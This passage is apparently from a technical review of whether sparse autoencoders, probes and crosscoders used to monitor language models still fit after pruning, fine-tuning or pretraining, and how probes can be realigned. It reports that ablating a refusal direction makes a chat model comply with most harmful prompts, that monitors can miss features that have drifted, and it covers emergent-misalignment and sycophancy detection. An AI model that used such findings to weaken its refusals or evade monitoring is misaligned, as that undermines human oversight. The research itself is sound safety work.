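| Gemma-2-2B | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 28.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 37.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50%, magnitude | 303,290 | 53.3% |

Borobia and colleagues recommend continuing to use existing SAEs on Wanda-pruned models, at least at moderate sparsity, and cite the 2.4% as support. But the model behind that figure has a perplexity of 34,020, so it can no longer predict text usefully. The SAE still explains almost 98% of the variance in that model's activations, but this doesn't show that its features still mean what they did. On the unpruned Gemma 3, about 11 active features explained 99% of the variance, which suggests that a few very large components dominate the total and are easy to reconstruct.

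The unpruned Gemma-2-2B again had an implausibly high perplexity (410), which Borobia and colleagues partly attribute to a context of only 256 tokens. Gupte and colleagues' pruned Gemma had a much lower perplexity, about 23 when calculated from its loss, so their result is the stronger evidence that an old SAE can still fit a working pruned model. But explained variance averages over all features, so it could stay high even if many individual features became less distinct.

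### Survival and causal importance

To track individual features, Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on the original and pruned versions of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their decoder directions. After 30% Wanda pruning, 67% of features survived in Gemma 3 and 79% in Gemma 2. After 30% magnitude pruning, only 52% survived in Gemma 3 and 21% in Gemma 2.

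Rare features survived far more often than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 after 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they depend on weights that many features share.

Rare features may also survive more often because of how the SAEs were trained. When two SAEs started from different random values, at most 3.9% of their features matched, even though both had learned from the same model. Survival rates of 50% to 80% between different models therefore almost certainly depend on both SAEs having started from the same random values. A rare feature receives few training updates, so it may match because it stayed near its starting direction in both SAEs. Duan's frozen SAE doesn't have this problem, and frequent features did worse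 there too, so the pattern is probably not just an artifact, though its size in the pruning study could still be exaggerated.

Borobia and colleagues then tested whether surviving features have more effect on the model's output. They removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the well-matched features and 0.696 for the poorly matched ones. Across all three models, before and after pruning, the two groups differed by at most 1.2%. They conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

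This is plausible, because a cosine doesn't measure how later layers respond, but the experiment was very unlikely to find anything else. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, so each measurement also included the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, which was 36% to 41% of the variance on the unpruned models. That effect would probably be much larger than the effect of removing one of 64 active features, in which case both groups would score about the same whatever the features did. Adding the reconstruction error back before running the later layers would isolate the effect of the feature.

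Gupte and colleagues give better evidence that old features can still affect a compressed model. They used SAE features on the residual stream of the pruned Gemma to change one fact about a city or a Nobel Prize winner while leaving other facts alone. The new SAE did slightly better on cities, scoring 0.64 for changing the country against 0.58 for the old SAE. The old SAE did better on prize winners, scoring 0.79 against 0.63 for changing the country of birth. These scores show that the old SAE still contains useful directions, but not that a feature labeled on the original model has kept its meaning.

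## Does a sparse dictionary still fit a fine-tuned model?

An SAE trained on a base model can usually reconstruct the activations of its fine-tuned versions, though less accurately than before. Its individual features are less dependable, because many of them can fire on different tokens after fine-tuning. Whether an old dictionary still fits can mean any of three things:

- Reconstruction: the dictionary can still rebuild the new model's activations.
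- Firing: a feature still fires on the same inputs.
- Effect: adding or removing a feature's direction still changes the model's behavior in the same way.

As with pruned models, an SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well even if its features no longer fire on the same inputs, because it can often rebuild a shifted activation from other features. Features that still fire on the same inputs may have a different effect, since the later layers may have changed.

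### Reconstruction on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, using the middle of the residual stream and text from the Pile, a large public collection. They then ran each chat model with its activations replaced by an SAE's reconstruction and measured the loss recovered:

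(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L is the model's average loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. L_clean is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. The table gives their results on the chat models.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Added loss | Variance explained |
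|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat version | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base version | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat version | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base version | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat version | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base version | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the old SAE looks almost perfect by loss recovered but clearly worse by variance explained. Loss recovered gives higher scores because it compares the SAE with a very poor baseline, in which the activation is set to zero. This raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, the same loss as guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens. A reconstruction that added 0.5 to the loss would still score 94%, even though it would raise perplexity by 65%. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the baseline very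 unrealistic.

The old SAE failed completely on Gemma v1 2B. Its explained variance was negative, which means that its reconstructions were further from the activations than a constant guess at the average. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference in weights between the base and chat versions of this model.

The table also excludes tokens whose activation vectors were extremely long. These made up about 0.2% of tokens or less, and most were the marker at the beginning of a text or early newlines. With them included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance on the chat version of Mistral, and −160% on Qwen. Training the SAE on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million in its original training, brought the Mistral figure back to 65%.

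Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give another example of how loss recovered can understate the difference between SAEs. They took the public Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers of the base Gemma-2-2B and made a second set by training them further on chat data. On the chat model's own answers, the original SAEs recovered 98% to 99% of the loss and the retrained ones 100%. But the model's loss was only 0.299 without any SAE, and the original SAEs added 0.13 to 0.18 to it, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for the retrained ones. Depending on the layer, the original SAE added four to seven times as much loss as the retrained one.

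### Different text or a different model?

An SAE may fit a chat model badly because fine-tuning changed the model, or because the SAE learned from web text and people use chat models for conversations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated these two causes. They trained SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the share of variance that each SAE failed to explain.

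Switching the text from web pages to conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change in text. The Qwen models showed almost no increase at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

The old SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The new SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap might have been larger with equal training.

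The results from Gemma v1 look like an exception, since both Gemma-2 models in this newer study behaved normally. But an operator can't know in advance whether an update will be another exception. Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, suggest first measuring how similar the activations of the base and fine-tuned models are. They tried this on Mistral-7B fine-tuned on math problems and Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code.

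| | Mistral-7B, math | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Variance explained, base → fine-tuned | 68% → 58% | 97% → −1,027% |
| Loss added by the SAE, base → fine-tuned | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Features that never fired, base → fine-tuned | 0.8% → 0.6% | 48.1% → 0.1% |
| Average correlation of feature values | 0.958 | 0.39 |

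In both cases, the similarity of the activations correctly indicated whether the SAE would still fit, but two cases can't establish a rule. The Python model is also derived from Gemma's chat version, on which the base SAE already fails, so the code training may have caused little of the failure. All the tests used the kind of text the SAEs were trained on, so the SAEs could fit worse on math problems or code.

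### Whether features fire on the same inputs

The last row of the table shows how similarly features fired before and after fine-tuning. Kutsyk and colleagues measured this by correlating each feature's values in the two models, as Duan later did for rounding. By Duan's cut-off of 0.9, most of the 1,000 sampled Mistral features would count as surviving. On Gemma, about a tenth of the sampled features still correlated above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues say this could be noise, but it suggests that a few features may keep firing on much the same tokens even when reconstruction fails.

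Most of Gemma's dead features, the dictionary entries that never fired on the base model during the test, fired after fine-tuning. An operator who counts active features would notice the change, but someone watching a single labeled feature might not. The newly active features fired only weakly, with values of at most 1.1 in the 100 examined.

Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens in the typical model, depending on depth. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features that fired in both models by the number that fired in either. This overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Their SAEs keep the 100 strongest features for each token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

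On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was also closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Its squared error was 30% to 70% of the base activation's, so the old dictionary could represent much of what fine-tuning had changed. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in new contexts, an effect they call feature drift.

The overlap probably overstates the drift. It counts the top 100 features equally, even though a small disturbance can replace the 100th with the 101st. The SAE may also switch between similar features, as it may after rounding. Weighting the overlap by the features' values would show how much of the activation's content had changed.

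### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) tested smaller updates than chat training by fine-tuning all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on single tasks. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. Chopra applied the original model's public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to activations from before and after training. Each table cell gives the average cosine between the old and new activations, then the average cosine between the old and new lists of feature values from SAEs with 262,144 features.

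| Training data | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| Harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

Feature values changed far more than activations, especially near the end of the network. Much of this change happened early in fine-tuning. After 400 examples of logical inference, the cosine similarity between the original and new feature values at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740.

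These results weaken the case for using activation similarity to test whether a dictionary still fits. At layer 22, the Gemma inference model's activations had a cosine of 0.960 with the originals, almost the same as the 0.965 for the math version of Mistral. An operator who saw only those two numbers would have expected the features to hold up about equally well in both models. But Mistral's features correlated 0.958 with their old values, while the cosine between Gemma's old and new feature values was 0.557. These last two figures aren't directly comparable, because the correlation follows one feature across tokens and the cosine compares all features on one token. The Mistral test also used a much earlier layer.

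A high cosine between activations can hide a large change if most of each activation's length comes from a part that is the same for every token. Suppose such a part supplies 95% of the squared length and doesn't change. If the total cosine is 0.96 and the lengths stay the same, the cosine c of the remaining part satisfies

0.95 + 0.05c = 0.96

which gives c = 0.2. The part that distinguishes one token from another would have changed almost completely. An SAE can store the constant part in its bias, in which case the feature values mainly reflect the rest.

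Some of the fall could also come from features close to their thresholds. Chopra doesn't compare fine-tuning with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the drift is specific to training. Chopra's formula also subtracts the decoder's bias before encoding, whereas McDougall and colleagues' formula for these SAEs doesn't. If Chopra's code also subtracts it, this distorted the feature values both before and after training.

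Safety training changed feature values much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other tasks did, judging by the cosines in the table. Chopra, however, concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disturbs early layers, because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. Those counts seem to differ because Chopra lists ten features for each direction of change that flips unusually many features, and found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

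### The refusal direction in an old dictionary

An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still fit one important direction poorly. Yeo and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and checked how well each set of SAEs could reconstruct it. The reconstruction from the SAEs trained further on chat data had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original direction, compared with 0.86 (an angle of about 31°) for the base SAEs.

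Yeo and colleagues still found features in the base SAEs that controlled refusal, and they suggest that chat SAEs would allow smaller and more accurate sets of features. Their comparison changed both the model and the text, since the further training used real conversations. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that new text alone could explain a good part of the improvement.

Galichin and colleagues used their own base SAE for the same model to test which features respond to harmful requests. For both the base and the chat version, they picked the 64 features whose values rose most from harmless to harmful prompts. Only five features were on both lists. A monitor that used the base model's list would therefore miss 59 of the 64 features that respond most strongly in the chat model.

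Part of this difference may come from the read-out position. It was the last token of the chat template in the chat model, and a newline after the request in the base model, which has no template. Cao and colleagues' frozen probes also lost the most separation on template tokens.

They then combined each list into the best approximation of the refusal direction and tried to control the chat model with it. Removing the chat list's approximation cut the share of harmful prompts with safe outcomes from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts. Removing the base list's approximation left about 70% of outcomes safe, and adding it made the model refuse less than 5% of harmless prompts.

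So directions from an old dictionary can strongly affect a chat model if someone selects them using the chat model's activations. This doesn't show that the features kept their old effect, because the base model doesn't refuse in this way and so provides no earlier effect to compare.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a feature can keep its effect. The team studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious when fine-tuned on wrong answers in a narrow domain, such as bad advice about car maintenance. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it, unchanged, to the chat version before and after this fine-tuning.

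The researchers ran the chat model and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers and ranked the features by how much their values rose after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behavior. They named one especially effective feature "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original chat model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

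The feature also seems to have kept its meaning through chat training. In the base model, it fired most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In the chat model, it fired on jailbreaks, particularly those in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules, and on text that users had flagged as offensive.

The old dictionary was also useful for monitoring the new models. The rise in this one feature separated all the malicious models from the others in the main comparison. The rise was already visible with 5% bad training data, when the models' answers still showed no misalignment.

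The method works because the feature fires more after fine-tuning. A rise in a feature's value can mean either that the model has changed in the way the label describes or that the label no longer fits. Wang and colleagues distinguished these cases by steering with the feature and reading the texts on which it fired.

Their results show that some features still work, but not how many, because the ten features were selected from 2.1 million. The main steering tests also pushed the original model in one direction and the fine-tuned models in the other, so they don't show whether the same push would affect both equally. Wang and colleagues note that the fine-tuning was brief and that they expected the activations to remain similar. For longer training, they suggest that other tools, such as crosscoders, may be necessary.

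### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary for two models at once. Researchers train it on pairs of activations that the two models compute for the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one for the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Its encoder turns both activations into a single list of feature values f, and two decoders rebuild each activation from that list:

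ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ·dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ·dⱼ,chat + b_chat

Each feature j thus has one value but two directions. If both directions are long, both models use the feature. If the base direction has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to be new in the chat model. The usual measure is

Δ = ½·(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. Δ is 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 when the base direction is zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" when Δ is above 0.9.

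A crosscoder needs activations from both the base and fine-tuned models, so it doesn't keep an old SAE usable for longer. An operator can use it to find concepts the old SAE may lack. But the original method for training crosscoders makes many of the base model's concepts look new.

### Why shared features can look new

The original method keeps features sparse with a penalty proportional to

Σ fⱼ·(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

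This creates two problems, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature).

Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose it contributes a vector of length c to one model's activation, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with length a. The loss for that model is

(c − a)² + λa

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is a = c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of length 2 in the chat model gets length 1.5, while the same concept with length 0.4 in the base model gets zero. The crosscoder then presents it as chat-only, although the base model has it too.

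Latent decoupling happens because the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one shared feature or splits it into two separate ones. A shared feature with value 1 and length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with value 1 and length 1, also add 2 in total. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

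### Latent scaling

To expose these cases, they check whether a supposedly new feature helps to explain the base model's activations after all. They take its chat direction d and find the multiple β that best fits the base activations over many tokens, by minimizing

Σ ‖β·f·d − h_base‖²

The solution is

β_base = Σ f·(d·h_base) / (‖d‖²·Σ f²)

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio β_base/β_chat, which is near 0 if the concept is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally strong in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.4/2, or 0.2, if nothing else in the activations correlated with the feature.

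The same calculation can show which problem occurred. If the feature explains the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model, its base direction has shrunk too far. If it explains the base reconstruction, other features already represent the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

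Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the original kind of crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features instead of penalizing their lengths. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two places under that limit instead of one, and no penalty pushes a weak direction to zero. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

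A causal test supported the new version, the BatchTopK crosscoder. The test took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, split them into a higher and a lower half, and added each half to the base model's activations. It then ran the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens tested, and the lower half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower. Over full answers, however, the reconstruction errors of both crosscoders accounted for slightly more of the difference between the models than the features did, so even a good crosscoder misses much of what chat training changed.

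### New features or old features in new places

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features include some that detect false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. These features might seem to contradict Galichin and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the base model has a direction for caution that fires on medical warnings, and chat training makes it also fire on harmful requests. The base model doesn't use the direction on those requests, so a crosscoder can learn a chat-only feature for them. That feature would pass the latent scaling test, because the concept is absent from the base activations on those tokens. But an old SAE would already contain the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish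 a new concept from an old one that fires in new situations. Comparing each chat-only direction with the directions in the old SAE would be a natural next check.

About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on chat template tokens. An operator who tests an old SAE only on plain text could therefore miss much of the change.

### Dictionaries across pretraining

An update can also come from further pretraining. In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues used crosscoders to decompose the weights of the model's output matrix, rather than its activations, across 32 checkpoints from a single pretraining run. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features were strong early in training and then faded.

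An SAE from the last checkpoint would probably lack such features and fit the earliest checkpoints poorly, though this is an inference from weights to activations. The mismatch may be limited to the very beginning of training. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256 of 143,000, only 0.02% of features followed this pattern.

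## Can an old tool be repaired or carried over without new labels?

Operators can often repair an old probe without new labels. The simplest way is to retrain it, which means running the old labeled prompts through the updated model and fitting w and b again. The labels remain valid if they describe the prompt ("this request is harmful") and not what the old model did with it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) recommends retraining whenever the labeled texts are still available. They may be unavailable if, for instance, someone deleted them or an outside vendor owns them.

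An operator without labeled texts can still use unlabeled ones to carry over an old tool. Realignment fits a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, so that the old probe can read them. Relative representations describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, which lets one probe work on several models. Both methods often work well for probes, but they sometimes fail without warning. Steering vectors are harder to carry over.

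### Fitting a realignment map

As before, h is the old model's activation for a prompt and h′ is the updated model's. To realign a frozen probe, an operator takes four steps:

1. Run the same unlabeled prompts through both models and save the activations from the probe's layer and token position.
2. Subtract each model's average activation, μ or μ′, to get centered activations x and x′.
3. Find the matrix A that brings the vectors Ax′ as close as possible to the vectors x.
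4. For each new activation h′, compute the old probe's score on A(h′ − μ′) + μ.

Because w·(Ax′) equals (Aᵀw)·x′, the last step is the same as using a new linear probe with

w′ = Aᵀw and b′ = b + w·μ − w′·μ′

so realignment adds no cost at run time. The new constant b′ also corrects for a shift common to all prompts.

A realigned probe is still a linear probe, so it can't separate the classes better than the best linear probe on the new activations. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusal, even newly trained probes recovered only part of the separation lost at the template's last token, so realignment would have been very unlikely to restore the rest.

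If A can be any matrix and there are fewer prompts than dimensions, it can fit the saved activations perfectly and still fail on other prompts. A common restriction is to require A to be orthogonal. Finding the best orthogonal A is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published an exact solution in 1966. The quantity to minimize, summed over prompts, is

Σ‖Ax′ − x‖² = Σ‖x′‖² + Σ‖x‖² − 2Σ x·(Ax′)

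The first term on the right doesn't contain A because an orthogonal matrix leaves lengths unchanged. Only the last sum depends on A, and it equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of AM, where

M = Σ x′xᵀ

A singular value decomposition writes M as UΛVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Λ has nonnegative numbers λₖ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With Q = VᵀAU, the trace becomes

trace(AM) = trace(QΛ) = Σ qₖₖλₖ

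Since Q is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when Q is the identity matrix, which gives

A = VUᵀ

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) applies the same solution within a single model, to rotate its activations for other languages toward those for English.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an update rotates every activation by about 37°, an angle with cosine 0.8 and sine 0.6. Four unlabeled prompts have these centered activations:

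| Old model, x | Updated model, x′ |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| (−2, 0) | (−1.6, −1.2) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −1) | (0.6, −0.8) |

Adding up the products x′xᵀ gives the following matrix, with a semicolon between rows:

M = [6.4, −1.2; 4.8, 1.6] = [0.8, −0.6; 0.6, 0.8] · [8, 0; 0, 2]

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition in which V is the identity. So A = [0.8, 0.6; −0.6, 0.8], the transpose of the first factor, which rotates activations back by 37°.

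Let the old probe be w = (1, 0), which reads only the first coordinate. Two other prompts had old activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), so both scored 1. The update moves them to (0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, −0.2), and the frozen probe now scores them 0.2 and 1.4. The realigned probe has weights Aᵀw = (0.8, 0.6) and scores both prompts 1 again. Real updates also change activations in ways that no rotation can undo, so the match is usually only approximate.

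### Fewer prompts than dimensions

The centered activations of n prompts span at most n − 1 dimensions, so if the model is wider than that, they leave part of the map A undetermined. Alpman and Altun fitted most of their maps on 600 sentences, for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, and set the undetermined part to zero. A probe carried over this way loses any component outside the dimensions those sentences span. They estimate that this loss alone caps the cosine between a carried probe and one trained on the new model at 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the task.

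For an update to the same model, it seems better to leave the undetermined directions unchanged. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to M before the decomposition would do this, because it favors the rotation closest to the identity. This follows from the algebra, but none of the studies discussed here tests it.

Using 20,000 sentences instead of 600 raised Alpman and Altun's AUC over their four main tasks only slightly, from 0.882 to 0.891. The kind of text mattered more on a test for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. The carried probe's AUC was 0.78 with 600 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and 0.85 with 5,000. It was 0.89 with a mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages, and 0.91 with unlabeled prompts from the same domain as the test.

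### Duan's repair experiment

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, covering all four kinds of probe and three updates. Each combination of model, update and layer had its own map, fitted on prompts separate from the test prompts. Duan doesn't specify whether the maps were rotations.

For each cell, Duan looked for the least demanding treatment that worked: leaving the probe alone, realigning it, recalibrating its scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, or retraining it fully. A treatment counted as working if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The probe needed no repair in 105 cells, and realignment was enough in the other 111.

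This criterion is lenient. A probe whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as repaired if it recovered to 0.85. In the bell-curve model, it would then catch about 20% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 50% originally.

For the two kinds of probe with detailed results, however, recovery was nearly complete. Privacy probes needed repair in 51 of 54 cells, after losing 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC. Realignment restored their AUC to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes needed repair in 27 cells and returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. These are the best label-free results, so if Duan tried several maps, picking the best may have raised the figures slightly. The other repairs were to 24 high-stakes and 9 refusal-compliance probes.

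Duan also tried a random orthogonal map and a map fitted on shuffled pairs, which matched each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt. Both made the probes perform much worse than using no map. The repair therefore depended on a real correspondence between the two models' activations. Duan reports only AUC, so the results don't show whether the old thresholds would have worked after realignment.

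Realignment requires activations from the old and new models on the same prompts. An operator who plans to delete the old model could save its activations and the prompts first. After several updates, it seems safer to map each new version directly to the original than to chain the maps. Alpman and Altun tried chains through a third model, with different sentences for each step. The median chain kept 96% to 99.9% of the direct map's above-chance AUC, depending on the task, but the worst kept 47%.

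### Describing prompts by their angles

A relative representation replaces an activation h with its angles to the activations h₁, …, hₖ of k anchor prompts:

rⱼ = arccos(h·hⱼ / (‖h‖·‖hⱼ‖))

If the same model computes h and the anchors, rotating or rescaling its whole residual stream leaves every angle unchanged. Adding the same vector to every activation does change the angles. The list of angles has k entries whatever the model's width, so a probe trained on it can run on a model of a different size.

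Bakker and Louizos took 300 or 600 anchors from each probe's training data. They joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they did not have to match layers between models. They applied probes trained on one model to another that had processed the same anchors. With several source models available, they chose the one whose probe transferred best to the other sources, which required no labels from the target.

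The table shows how much above-chance AUC the carried probes kept, compared with probes of the same kind trained on the target model.

| What the probe predicts | Share of above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose to a trivia question | 99.1% |
| Which answer is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 85.0% |
| Whether a math solution in progress will turn out correct | 88.1% |

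Ordinary probes didn't transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although the two models have the same width and number of layers. On the safety tasks, the probes' average AUC was 0.50, which is chance level.

The anchored probes lost more performance at low false-positive rates. On math problems, at a 10% false-positive rate, a carried-over probe had 39% recall, compared with 49% for a probe trained on the target model.

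Carried-over probes can also fail even when the new model still represents the property. On GPT-OSS-20B, the carried-over math probe had an AUC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. Probes for the correct trivia answer transferred well to the same model, with an AUC of 0.944, so one probe's success doesn't mean another will transfer. GPT-OSS was the only model in the math tests with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward networks. Bakker and Louizos say this may have contributed to the math probe's failure, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

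### Anchored probes after an update

Anchored probes also lost less AUC than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned the models on refusals. The table gives the range of losses across four fine-tuning settings, where one point is 0.01 AUC. Each single-layer probe used one of the six layers that the six-layer probes used together.

| Probe | Source of anchor activations | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
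|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | – | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
| Angles, six layers | Old model | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |
| Angles, six layers | Updated model | 3.2–6.5 | 0.2–1.5 |
| Angles, one layer | Old model | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Angles, one layer | Updated model | 2.6–7.6 | 3.3–6.7 |

The improvement may come more from using six layers than from using angles. On the 7B model, single-layer angle probes with the old anchors did no better than ordinary probes overall, and in some settings did much worse. The six-layer probes were far more stable, perhaps because the update disturbed some layers less than others. The update results don't include an ordinary probe on all six layers, which would be the right comparison.

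Keeping the old anchor activations also removes the protection against rotation, because the angles then compare vectors from two different coordinate systems. Reusing them worked for small adapters, but it should fail on a model quantized with QuaRot, which would have to process the anchors again.

### Carrying probes between model families

Alpman and Altun tested Procrustes maps on all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Switching between these models is a much larger change than fine-tuning. For harmful messages, XSTest prompts and difficult math problems, the transferred difference-of-means probes still kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the target model. For the truth of statements in TruthfulQA, they kept about 86%.

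Logistic probes often transferred less well than difference-of-means probes, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.97 on XSTest. Alpman and Altun found that the directions with the most variation in activations match best between models, while logistic regression can rely heavily on directions with little variation. A probe optimized for the old model may therefore transfer poorly.

Their method also beat Bakker and Louizos's anchored logistic probes, with a median AUC of 0.88 against 0.71 over the four tasks. But both methods used SQuAD sentences as anchors in this comparison. Bakker and Louizos normally draw anchors from the probe's own training data, so their probes might have done better with those.

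For some tasks, training a new probe on a few labeled examples would work as well as carrying over the old one. The carried-over probe matched a new probe trained on at most 4 examples for XSTest, about 20 for harmful messages and TruthfulQA, and 57 for math difficulty.

Transferring a probe is less suitable for predicting a model's own behavior. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, here meaning that a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. Difference-of-means probes had an AUC of 0.78 on the model they were trained on and 0.71 after transfer. On prompts where the user's opinion opposed the model's original answer, almost all of the drop occurred because the old and new models gave in on different prompts, and the transferred probe was still partly predicting the old model's behavior.

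Setting a threshold may also require some knowledge of the labels. When Alpman and Altun used safe XSTest prompts to set a 5% false-alarm rate, the carried-over probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for a probe trained on the target model. When they set the threshold with benign prompts from another dataset, the carried-over probe flagged 31% of safe XSTest prompts. The probe trained on the target model flagged 27%, so most of this problem came from the choice of prompts rather than the transfer.

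### Why a closer fit can carry a probe less well

Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, which matched the activations more closely than a rotation but transferred probes less well. One was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in the matrix. The table shows results with 20,000 sentences, and its last column compares the carried probe with the target model's difference-of-means direction.

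| Map | Cosine of mapped and true activations | Probe AUC | Cosine of carried and target probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.65 | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.09 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.852 | 0.07 |

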